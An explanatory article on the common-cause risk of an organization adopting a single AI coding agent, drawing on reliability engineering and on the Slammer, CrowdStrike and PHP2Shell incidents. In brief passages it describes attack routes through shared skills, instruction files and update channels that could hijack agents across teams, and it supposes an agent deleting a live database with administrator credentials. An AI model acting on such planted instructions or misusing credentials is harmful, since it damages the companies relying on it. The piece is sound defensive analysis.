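# Monoculture risk when an organization adopts a single AI coding agent

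## What does an organization share when everyone uses the same coding agent?

An AI coding agent is a program that writes, runs and changes software with little supervision. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a failing test, and the agent edits the relevant files, runs the test and tries again until it passes. JetBrains (2026), which sells AI programming tools, found that 90% of developers regularly used some kind of AI programming tool at work in January 2026.

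A company that settles on one coding agent has fewer tools to buy, secure and support. It also creates a monoculture, a group of systems that share a component, so a flaw in that component affects them all. However, a coding agent is made of parts from several suppliers, and two teams can share some of those parts but not others.

### The parts of a coding agent

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The model is the trained language model that produces text and code. The harness is the software around the model that lets it read files, run commands and call tools. The harness runs in a loop. It sends the model the task and the history so far, carries out the next step the model returns, and adds the result to the history.

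Barbaste and colleagues divide the harness into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the safety controls and permissions, the coordination of helper agents, and the extensions. The smallest harness they studied covers all seven in about 100 lines of Python, and its reported scores on a standard bug-fixing benchmark are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. Most of what users share in a large commercial harness is therefore code for safety, recovery, cost control and extensions, which has little to do with programming skill. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) divides much the same material into twelve dimensions.

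An agent used inside a company has five further layers. Instruction files are plain text files, stored with a project's code, that give the agent the project's rules and commands. Connected tools are outside programs, such as databases and issue trackers, that the agent can call. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens the agent uses, and they largely determine what it could read, change or destroy if it failed or were hijacked. The update channel delivers new versions of the harness. The hosting layer consists of the computers that run the model, which usually belong to the vendor or a cloud provider.

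Teams that use the same coding agent also share its update channel, which is easy to overlook. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five open-source harnesses, and they document one update that installed itself without user action. They also ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 bug-fixing tasks while keeping the model fixed. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text that vendors bill for. Every change that they identified as the cause of a drop in quality had passed the project's own automated checks. They tested only one harness in depth, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. Still, the results show that an agent's behavior can change while the model stays the same, and automatic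 updates can bring such a change to every team in a company within days.

### Different products, same parts

Two agents with different names can have much in common. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. OpenHands, an open-source agent, can run Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Gemini CLI as its engine. Aider, also open source, has settings for more than 350 models, so a team using Aider and a team using Claude Code may both depend on Anthropic's Claude models.

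Coding agents also overlap in how they connect to outside tools. Barbaste and colleagues found the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect outside programs to an agent, in eight of their eleven systems. Nine accept "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task calls for them. One of these, OpenCode, also searches the folder where Claude Code keeps its skills, so a harmful skill that a developer installed for Claude Code would also be available to OpenCode. Four of the systems can fetch skills from online registries.

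Different coding agents can also share an instruction file. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and found that 26.3% had AGENTS.md, which agents from many vendors read, or CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads. In 1,540 of the 2,388 repositories with both, CLAUDE.md merely pointed to AGENTS.md. A bad instruction in AGENTS.md would therefore reach agents from several vendors.

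Nuclear engineers face this problem with pumps and valves. In *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats fully diverse components as safe from failing together, but warns about diverse components that contain identical parts. Similarly, a company that buys a second coding agent as a precaution may get one that runs on the same model as the first.

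Conversely, two teams using the same product can run quite different agents. Codex, OpenAI's agent, combines settings the company imposes on its machines with settings for the individual user, the project and the session. One team may let the agent run commands unattended with an administrator's keys, while another may confine it to a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and commands it can reach. The same flaw would then cause a serious incident for the first team but only a minor problem for the second. Company-wide settings can protect teams by forbidding risky choices at the other levels, but they are also shared, so a mistake in them affects everyone.

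Instruction files appear to vary more than any other layer, at least between organizations. Zarzycki found that only 3.4% of the instruction sets shared a paragraph word for word with those of at least two other owners, and that maintainers had edited four in five after creating them. But the study compared different owners, so it would not detect uniformity within a company that copies one template into all of its repositories.

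### Three ways of failing together

Reliability engineers use the term "common cause" for a single flaw or event that makes several systems fail together. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide it into a root cause, which is the underlying defect, and a coupling factor, which is whatever the systems share that exposes them all to that defect. Their examples of coupling factors include the same software, procedures and staff. The layers of a coding agent are also coupling factors, and different layers expose teams to different kinds of failure.

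One shared risk is a repeated flaw. If a model tends to leave out a certain security check, or an instruction file recommends an unsafe library, the agent writes the same weakness into many programs. Nothing breaks at the time, but the weakness accumulates over months. When the vendor corrects the agent, the existing code keeps the flaw, so each team has to find and repair its own copies.

Review by the same agent gives little protection here. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for agents in a single organization failing on the same inputs when they are built on the same or similar models. They consider the risk highest when all the agents use one base model, but note that different models still share training data and training methods. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*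 (2026) concludes that agreement between similar agents is weak evidence of correctness, and measurements show that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. This matters more as companies hand review to AI. In a survey by the software vendor Jellyfish (2026), code review rose from 20% to 49% of reported uses within a year, second only to writing code.

An attacker who gains control of the update channel, or of a tool or skill that all teams have connected, can reach every installation within hours. A faulty update can spread just as quickly without an attacker. Using two agents with different models offers no protection if both load the same compromised skill. The damage depends far more on the agents' credentials and permissions than on how well the model programs.

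Finally, the model's host can go down, which halts agents in every team that depends on it. This is usually the mildest of the three, because the existing code is unharmed and work resumes when the host recovers. It is worse during an emergency, because engineers who rely on the agent to repair software can't use it.

Some failures that affect many teams at once do not result from sharing a coding agent. If one team's agent breaks an internal library that fifty other teams depend on, all fifty suffer, but they would have suffered just as much if each had used a different agent. Smith and Watson's definition of common cause failure, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider perhaps the most comprehensive, excludes such cascades, in which one failure causes the others.

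### One company and a whole industry

Uniformity within a company can exist without uniformity across its industry, and vice versa. If each company used a single but different agent, a bad update would stop one company and leave its competitors, suppliers and customers working. If every company used the same mixture of five agents, a flaw in one agent would not stop any company entirely, but it would hurt all of them on the same day. Outside help would then be scarce, and an insurer that covered many of them would receive the claims together.

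Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that relies on one family of models for its code. In a securities filing, it reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026 (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026). The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also reported in the filing that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026). The Decoder had given a factor of eight for the second quarter, so either output rose sharply within months or the two figures count different kinds of code. Anthropic sells the product and is surely an extreme case, but it shows how far one family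 of models can come to dominate a company's code. A flaw that appears at a constant rate per line would appear far more often at such volumes.

Anthropic's engineers took up Claude Code without being ordered to. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) recounts that everybody was using it, so the chief executive asked whether someone was forcing them to. Other companies have pushed harder. Amazon, for example, has steered its engineers to its own agent, Kiro.

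It is hard to establish how many companies have standardized on one coding agent, since surveys mostly ask engineers what they use, not employers what they allow. In one such survey, which corsummit summarizes, 56% of engineers at companies with more than 10,000 employees used GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, while 75% of those at small startups used Claude Code. *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), The Pixel Pioneers' reprint of the survey, credits Copilot's lead at large companies to Microsoft's skill in selling to them, which would fit central purchasing. But these are shares of engineers, so 56% could mean that about half of the large companies have standardized completely or that none has. The same article notes that Block, Meta and Google have built agents for internal use. Such an agent can be a monoculture within its company and barely show up in industry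 figures.

The industry seems to use a mix of products. Copilot led Jellyfish's survey in 2025 with 42% and came third in 2026, when the top three tools were within nine percentage points of one another. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that only 22.2% to 28.7% of 128,018 GitHub projects used agents. The underlying models may be more concentrated. Among the projects in Zarzycki's census that had agent instructions and recent commits (saved changes) marked as AI-assisted, 88% had at least one commit with a Claude marker. That number probably overstates Claude's position, because some agents mark their commits by default and others do not.

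### What sharing does to the odds

A calculation with invented figures shows what using the same agent does and doesn't change. Suppose a company has 200 teams, each with a 1% chance per year of a serious agent failure.

If each of 200 teams has a 1% chance of failure per year, the expected number of affected teams is two per year, whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, at least one team fails in about 87 years out of 100, usually only a handful do, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about 4 in 100,000. If the failures are fully shared, all 200 teams fail together in one year out of 100 on average, and none fail in the other 99.

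Harm usually grows faster than the number of teams that fail at once, so a company has reason to prefer small, separate failures to one that hits every team. Two failed teams can borrow people from the other 198, but if all 200 fail, there is nobody to borrow from, and a product may go down together with its backup. On the other hand, a shared flaw needs to be diagnosed only once, and Reid and colleagues count easier maintenance and predictability among the benefits of standardizing.

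By the same calculation, a company under full sharing has an 82% chance of going twenty years without a failure. Coding agents have been in wide use for far less time, so a clean record proves little about the risk.

Real cases fall between the extremes. Reliability engineers commonly describe them with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits each unit's failure rate λ into a separate part and a shared part:

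λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

β is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a common cause, and the model assumes that a common cause makes every unit fail. With β = 10%, each team's 1% chance of failure splits into a 0.9% chance of failing separately and a 0.1% chance of a failure that affects every team. The expected number of failures stays at 2 (1.8 separate and 0.2 shared), but the chance of a year with very many failures rises steeply.

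| Shared part (β) | Expected teams affected per year | Chance of a year with no failure | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all 200 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 13% | 4 in 100,000 | practically zero |
| 1% | 2 | 14% | 14 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 2 | 16% | 102 in 100,000 | 100 in 100,000 |
| 100% | 2 | 99% | 1,000 in 100,000 | 1,000 in 100,000 |

If the shared part of failure risk, β, is 10%, a year with ten or more failed teams is about 25 times as likely as it would be if teams failed independently, and nearly all of that probability comes from the common cause. Once β exceeds roughly 0.4%, the common cause is a more likely explanation for such a year than coincidence. A company could therefore trace almost all of its agent failures to local causes, conclude that its teams are practically independent, and underestimate the risk it has most reason to fear,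 which is many teams failing in the same year.

For coding agents, a β of 10% is best read as an illustration. The IAEA suggests 0.1 as a presumably conservative figure for a first screening of plant equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves, and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that connect them. Much of this equipment wears out, and tends to do so one piece at a time. Software does not wear out, and identical copies given identical inputs will usually fail alike, which is a reason to use a higher β, though differences in tasks, settings and credentials are reasons to use a lower one. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the approach to software in digital control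 systems, and also look for a shared cause together with a coupling mechanism.

The assumption that a common cause affects every team is also too strict for most of the layers described above, because teams run different versions and grant different permissions. Vesely's binomial failure rate model, from 1977, instead gives each unit some probability of failing in a common-cause shock. If that probability is one in four for each team, shocks must come once in 250 years instead of once in 1,000 to keep each team's shared risk at 0.1%, and each shock disables about 50 teams. For the same risk per team, differences in versions and permissions therefore make the worst case smaller, but they make a year with ten or more failures about four times as likely.

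Adding copies of the same agent does not reduce the failures they share. In Rausand and Lundteigen's formulas for redundant safety equipment, the common-cause term is the same for two units as for three, because a common cause disables them all. They describe removing root causes, for instance through better testing, which reduces both separate and shared failures. They also describe weakening the coupling between units, by separating them or making them different, which targets only shared failures.

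## What did earlier software monocultures show?

The best-known warning about a software monoculture concerned Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that this dominance was itself a security risk. The trade group that published the report had long campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly, but said that it and the seven specialists who wrote the report had reached their conclusions independently. Geer, the lead author, lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the report (eWeek, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006).

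### One exploit, many targets

Geer and colleagues explain that attackers gain the use of other people's machines by exploiting flaws already in the software. If nearly all machines run the same software, an attacker hardly needs to guess what is on the next one, and an attack can spread from machine to machine. Geer and colleagues call this "cascade failure". Reliability engineers would also see a common cause, because each machine is compromised through its own copy of the same flaw.

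Geer and colleagues recommended diversification, like farmers who grow more than one crop, because backup machines with the same flaw would fall to the same attack. They doubted that the market would produce it, because Microsoft's tightly connected products made it hard for customers to leave. Their boldest proposal was to cap any operating system at 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

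The report also claims, on weaker grounds, that Windows was unusually flawed. It estimates that Microsoft's operating systems have four to six times as much code as their competitors, assumes that complexity grows with the square of code volume, and concludes, without a count of actual flaws, that they have 15 to 35 times as many. The case against monoculture doesn't depend on this estimate, since even a well-made product has some flaws, and all its users share them.

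Identical targets are attractive because an attacker can spread the cost of one exploit across all of them. Suppose developing an exploit costs $100,000, using it costs almost nothing, and 10,000 companies run the affected product. The attack is profitable if the average company is worth more than $10 to the attacker. If the companies divide evenly among three products, each exploit reaches a third of them, and the average company must be worth more than $30. Diversity therefore deters attackers when a victim is worth between $10 and $30. Above $30, developing all three exploits is profitable.

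Attackers were already combining exploits in 2003. Geer and colleagues note that the Nimda worm could spread through any of five flaws. Using several products also deters attackers less as exploits get cheaper. If AI tools cut the cost of each exploit to $10,000, three products deter an attacker only when a victim is worth between $1 and $3.

### Slammer, 2003

Slammer, a self-copying program also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003. It exploited an error in Microsoft's SQL Server database and in a related product, MSDE 2000. Weaver, Staniford and colleagues note in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* that the exploit code came partly from an already published exploit. The whole worm fitted into a single network packet.

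*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. The analysts' announcement to network operators, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (NANOG, 2003), reports at least 75,000 victims, and probably considerably more. The antivirus company McAfee estimated 250,000, according to *"Slammer" worm chokes the internet* (Knight, 2003). Slammer did its damage by flooding networks and disabling database servers, and carried no code to destroy or steal data.

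The Slammer worm supports the mechanism that Geer and colleagues describe, but it fits their focus on Windows less well. Knight reported that most desktop computers escaped because they did not run the database that Slammer attacked. Slammer still disrupted networks around the world through a component with a modest number of users.

The proposed 50% cap would also have given defenders only about two more minutes against Slammer. Moore, Paxson and colleagues explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that Slammer picked addresses at random, and that such a worm at first grows exponentially. The growth rate is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so if half of the 75,000 servers had run a different database, Slammer would have doubled every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5. Leaving aside the congestion that slowed the real worm, it would have taken about 4.3 minutes to grow from one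 machine to 37,500, compared with about 2.3 minutes to reach 75,000 without the cap. The cap would still have been well worth having, because it would have spared half of the servers.

Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Every user of the product could have installed the same fix, but many had not. Automatic updates are the obvious solution, and they were central to the next case.

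### CrowdStrike, 2024

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of systems. No attack caused the crash, and an attacker could not have exploited the error, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

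CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. New versions of the sensor go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification program. Between versions, the company sends "channel files" containing patterns for the sensor to look for, which it classes as configuration data, not code.

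CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the full account. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of pattern whose definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed to read the value. One of two patterns released on July 19 required a specific value there. When the sensor tried to read the missing 21st entry, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

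Several layers of testing missed the mismatch. The 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field. The tool that checked new channel files relied on the same faulty definition, expected 21 inputs, and approved the file. The sensor did not check the length of the list. The tests were supposed to be independent safeguards, but they shared assumptions with the software they tested. Several earlier patterns of the same type had worked without trouble on customers' machines, so earlier use had not revealed the fault either.

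CrowdStrike released the file to all its customers at once, without trying it on a small group first. Customers could delay new versions of the sensor, but not channel files. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, at 05:27 UTC. By then, many computers were crashing each time they started and could not fetch the corrected file, so technicians had to repair them by hand. It took until July 29 for about 99% of Windows sensors to be back online.

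The 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, so a limit on market share like the one Geer and colleagues proposed would have been far too high to apply. The harm was large because the customers included many airlines, hospitals and banks, and a company that buys such a sensor usually wants it on every machine. For a company deciding what to standardize on, the share of its own machines that run the product, which is often close to 100%, matters more than the vendor's market share.

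### PHP2Shell, 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP (Booth and Down, 2026, *Flaw in PHP computer language leads to shutdown of websites around world*). In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, together known as PHP2Shell, came to light that could let outsiders run commands on a web server without logging in. They exposed far more systems than Slammer or the CrowdStrike update, but they seem to have done much less damage.

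The fullest history is in the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), which describes two flaws. One appears when a request reaches PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, and PHP later treats half-finished data as valid. The other appears when a fatal error leaves PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request. Both are in code that nearly every request uses. The 70% figure overstates the exposure, because the danger depended on the setup. With Apache and mod_php, a common setup, an attacker could use the memory-limit flaw under default settings before any of the website's own code ran. With PHP-FPM, another common setup, the known attacks went through the website's code.

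A PHP developer found the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, while fixing an issue from an external audit. The security team worked out several repairs, but each risked breaking existing programs, making new attacks possible or forcing changes on many outside extensions. The team was small and decided by consensus, and work stalled repeatedly over months. The Foundation calls this a structural failure. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause, and Calif's report showed that attackers could exploit it. PHP's popularity made the repair harder, because so much other software depended on the code, but it also attracted the outside researchers who showed how urgent the repair was.

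News of the flaws leaked on October 20, two days before the planned release, and PHP issued emergency fixes the next day. Many operators took sites down while they patched. *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (Alion, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation shut down several systems, which cut some users off from parts of Wikipedia, and that websites of the Finnish government and Edinburgh's council also went offline. Britain ordered dozens of official sites offline, and the BBC also rushed to protect its services, according to *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (McElroy, 2026). Most of the visible disruption that week came from these precautions.

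Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws to October 17. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses by October 26, but that exploitation was still not widespread. The best evidence of success came from a researcher's decoy servers, where attackers ran 35 commands on October 24, though Constantin's *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (2026) says the decoys had a setup that favored the attack. Constantin also relays a security company's claim that a chain of exploits had taken over more than 25 servers. Palo Alto Networks withdrew an earlier report linking the flaws to a break-in at a European government agency, according to Alspach's *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026).

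Luitjes (2026), in *I want my Wednesday back*, argues that such a widespread flaw did not produce another Slammer because PHP servers are less alike than they look. The public exploit had to match the exact build and depended on how the server handled traffic, so attacking an unfamiliar busy site could take days of conspicuous trial and error. This was a developer's reading of the published code after two days, and a better exploit could prove it wrong. The chief executive of the security firm Trail of Bits said the firm had already built one that worked on standard setups but had not released it. Emergency patching and shutdowns also removed many targets. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether the profession had overreacted, which was hard to answer because nobody knows what would have happened to the sites if they had stayed online unpatched.

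The variety that hindered attackers also slowed the repair. Where systems were uniform and well documented, one fix could cover many of them. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) describes securing more than 300 websites in 24 hours, though the post also promotes the tool used. But PHP 8.1 and older versions no longer had regular support and received only minimal fixes, and Cisco and Oracle had to find where their own products used PHP. The shared fix also left one vulnerability open, which PHP patched in November along with six other critical ones, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Everyone who had patched in October had to patch again.

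### When diversity helps

Some specialists rejected the case against monoculture as soon as Geer and colleagues made it. Weimer (2003), writing on the Full Disclosure mailing list, agreed that diversity was good but wanted companies to spend enough on managing a uniform environment first. Weimer believed that most companies with such an environment were taking no countermeasures.

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven specialists who wrote *CyberInsecurity*, later came to a similar view. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), half of a debate with the security engineer Marcus Ranum, Schneier wrote that worms never infect everyone because computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and patches. Schneier also argued that diversity is expensive and requires expertise, and that one system locked down by experts is safer than two maintained by less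 skilled staff. Schneier added that two systems are little better than one, since diversity in nature involves hundreds or millions of variants, and that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts.

Whether that last point counts against diversity depends on which harm a company fears. Suppose two products each have a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year, independently of each other. A company that uses both has a 9.75% chance of at least one flaw, compared with 5% if it uses one, but only a 0.25% chance that both are flawed. Using both is worse if a single break-in would ruin the company, for example by exposing its customer records. It is much better if the company can survive losing half its systems but not all.

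In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Cornell computer scientists Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider distinguish three kinds of attack. Configuration attacks exploit bad settings, such as a default password. A monoculture helps against these because administrators can learn one system well and set it up correctly everywhere. Technology attacks exploit programming errors, as Slammer did, and diversity can stop the same exploit from working on every machine. Trust attacks abuse legitimate access, for example with a stolen password, and neither uniformity nor diversity helps much against them. Birman and Schneider conclude that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defense.

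Automated diversity means making copies of one product differ in ways that affect attackers but not users. The most common form is address-space layout randomization, which places parts of a program at unpredictable positions in memory. Many exploits depend on the location of a particular piece of code, and if the attacker guesses wrong, the program usually crashes instead of doing what the attacker intended. In March 2006, Microsoft announced what eWeek calls "code-scrambling diversity" for Windows Vista, and Geer took the company's direction as "total vindication".

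If Slammer had faced 256 equally likely positions, only one attempt in 256 would have succeeded, and the worm would have doubled about every 36 minutes instead of every 8.5 seconds. Even if every server restarted immediately after a failed attempt, reaching 75,000 servers would have taken roughly ten hours instead of a few minutes, which is long enough for people to respond. Splitting the servers between two databases would have gained two minutes and cost much more to run.

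But an attacker who can read part of a program's memory can work out where its code and data are despite randomization. The attacks on the PHP decoy servers leaked usable memory contents, and the Trail of Bits exploit reportedly worked with randomization switched on. Randomization also doesn't prevent bugs that don't depend on memory location. CrowdStrike's sensor would have tried to read the missing 21st entry wherever the list was in memory.

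### What carries over to coding agents

Coding agents resemble the Falcon sensor most closely in how they are updated. The vendor supplies new versions centrally and may also change the model or its instructions without releasing a new version of the program. CrowdStrike's failure came from that second kind of change, which got less testing than the main product. The Qwen Code updates that automated checks missed were a milder case. Releasing updates in stages would initially expose fewer teams to a bad one.

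Coding agents also have high privileges, but the damage they can cause is different. An agent normally runs outside the kernel, so a faulty update is unlikely to stop a computer from starting. But the agent may hold credentials for source code, cloud accounts or live databases. After the CrowdStrike crash, technicians could delete one file and restart the machine, whereas a database that an agent deletes with an administrator's credentials may be unrecoverable.

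When agents read the same kinds of material and respond alike, an attacker could develop one attack on an agent and reuse it against every company that uses that agent. Adding a second agent would deter the attacker only if attacking it took a lot of additional work, which is doubtful if both agents run the same model.

The comparison is weaker for what the agents produce. Identical copies of Falcon all crashed on the same file, but a language model can give different answers to the same request. This variation resembles randomization, but it wasn't designed as a defense and may not change the parts that matter. An attack that succeeded only one time in five would still hit about 40 of 200 teams on the first try, and the attacker could try again. Variation also makes faults harder to notice. CrowdStrike found its error within 78 minutes because millions of machines crashed at once, but an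 agent that omits a security check in one program out of twenty could do so for months before anyone noticed.

The code that agents write also differs from one company to the next. A PHP exploit could work on many sites because they all ran the same PHP code. If an agent leaves a similar weakness in two companies' billing systems, an attacker still has to find it in each and adapt the exploit. This extra work gives companies some protection, but AI tools that audit code are making weaknesses easier to find. The protection is also weaker when the weaknesses are similar, because an attacker who knows which mistake an agent tends to make knows what to look for.

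## Do coding agents make the same mistakes?

A second coding agent protects a company from the first one's mistakes only if it makes different ones. Engineers faced this problem with human programmers when they wanted critical software to keep working despite its bugs. One answer, from 1978, was N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

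Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one, so the method stayed rare outside safety-critical systems. Coding agents make extra versions cheap, and researchers are using the method again. Their experiments are the most direct way to find out whether agents fail on the same inputs, because the experimenters run every version on the same tests and know the right answers.

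### One program by 27 students

In the classic 1986 test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student because a single set might have removed the same faults from all the programs. The versions then ran on a million random inputs, and a thoroughly tested reference program supplied the right answers.

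Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, they would have coincided on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blogger's reanalysis.

The shared faults appeared at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in the limited precision the program used. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of the two. One of these programs failed 231 times because of this mistake, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too. Knight and Leveson attribute the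 shared faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared mistakes.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written in complete isolation can fail together. Their model gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the proportion of all the programs such programmers might write that would fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs is the chance that one program fails. Two separately written programs both fail on a given input with probability θ(x)², and averaging over the inputs gives

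P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value expected if failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Keeping the teams apart therefore doesn't make their failures independent.

In each of the invented cases below, a program fails on 1% of inputs overall, and only hard inputs cause failures. The cases differ only in how difficulty is spread across inputs.

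| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a program fails on a hard input | Two programs both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.25% | 80% | 0.8% | 1.12% |

When half of all programs fail on the hard inputs, a majority vote among three programs is no better than a single program. When more than half fail, voting makes the results worse because the wrong programs outvote the right ones.

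If the two programs come from different agents, A and B, each agent has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is large if both agents struggle with the same inputs, zero if their difficulties are unrelated, and negative if each is good where the other is bad. So the value of a second agent depends on how much its difficulties differ from those of the first, which can only be found by measuring.

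### The same program by five coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with a total of 23 models, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Each of the resulting 69 configurations wrote one program.

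Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 admission tests. In the other 21 cases, 12 configurations never produced the required file, 5 programs crashed and 4 gave a wrong answer. As Shape of Code points out, these agents got no chance to fix their code. Of the 48 admitted programs, 27 made no mistakes on a million random inputs.

The remaining 21 programs did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 that independence would predict. This comparison understates how alike the failures were, because one program that failed 10,469 times accounts for most of the expected coincidences. Without it, the same formula predicts about 31, while the observed number stays at 429. Because one outlier changes the ratio of observed to expected coincidences so much, comparing that ratio with the students' would not show whether agents' mistakes are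 more alike than people's.

Ron and colleagues also compared the programs in pairs. A correlation between two programs' failures is defined only if both failed at least once, which left 52 pairs from the same harness and 158 from different harnesses. Both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of the same-harness pairs (65%) and 87 of the different-harness pairs (55%), so changing the agent helped only a little.

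These percentages exclude every pair with a flawless program, including all pairs with Codex, whose 11 admitted programs never failed. Across all pairs, 15% of same-harness pairs and 10% of different-harness pairs failed identically. Two agents were therefore fairly unlikely to produce an identical fault, mainly because many programs had no faults.

Most of the shared failures involved one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the triangle has an obtuse angle. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would report that these points don't fit in a circle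 of radius 6.

The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits this mistake less well than another fault, where the specification didn't say how to measure an angle, because whether points fit inside a circle has a definite answer. Using the circumcircle seems to be a tempting shortcut, much like comparing cosines was for some of the students in 1986.

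### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues then simulated majority voting for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But the averages don't show which failures the voting removed.

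The published counts are exactly consistent if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A group of three fails on all 419 if it contains at least two of those 18 programs, and 5,406 groups do. Another 46 groups contain one other pair of programs, which fail together on about ten inputs. The total is 5,452, which is the number of groups that failed at least once. On this assumption, the average failures divide as follows:

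| | On the 419 shared inputs | On all other inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single program | 157 | 230 | 387 |
| Majority of three | 131 | 0.03 | 131 |

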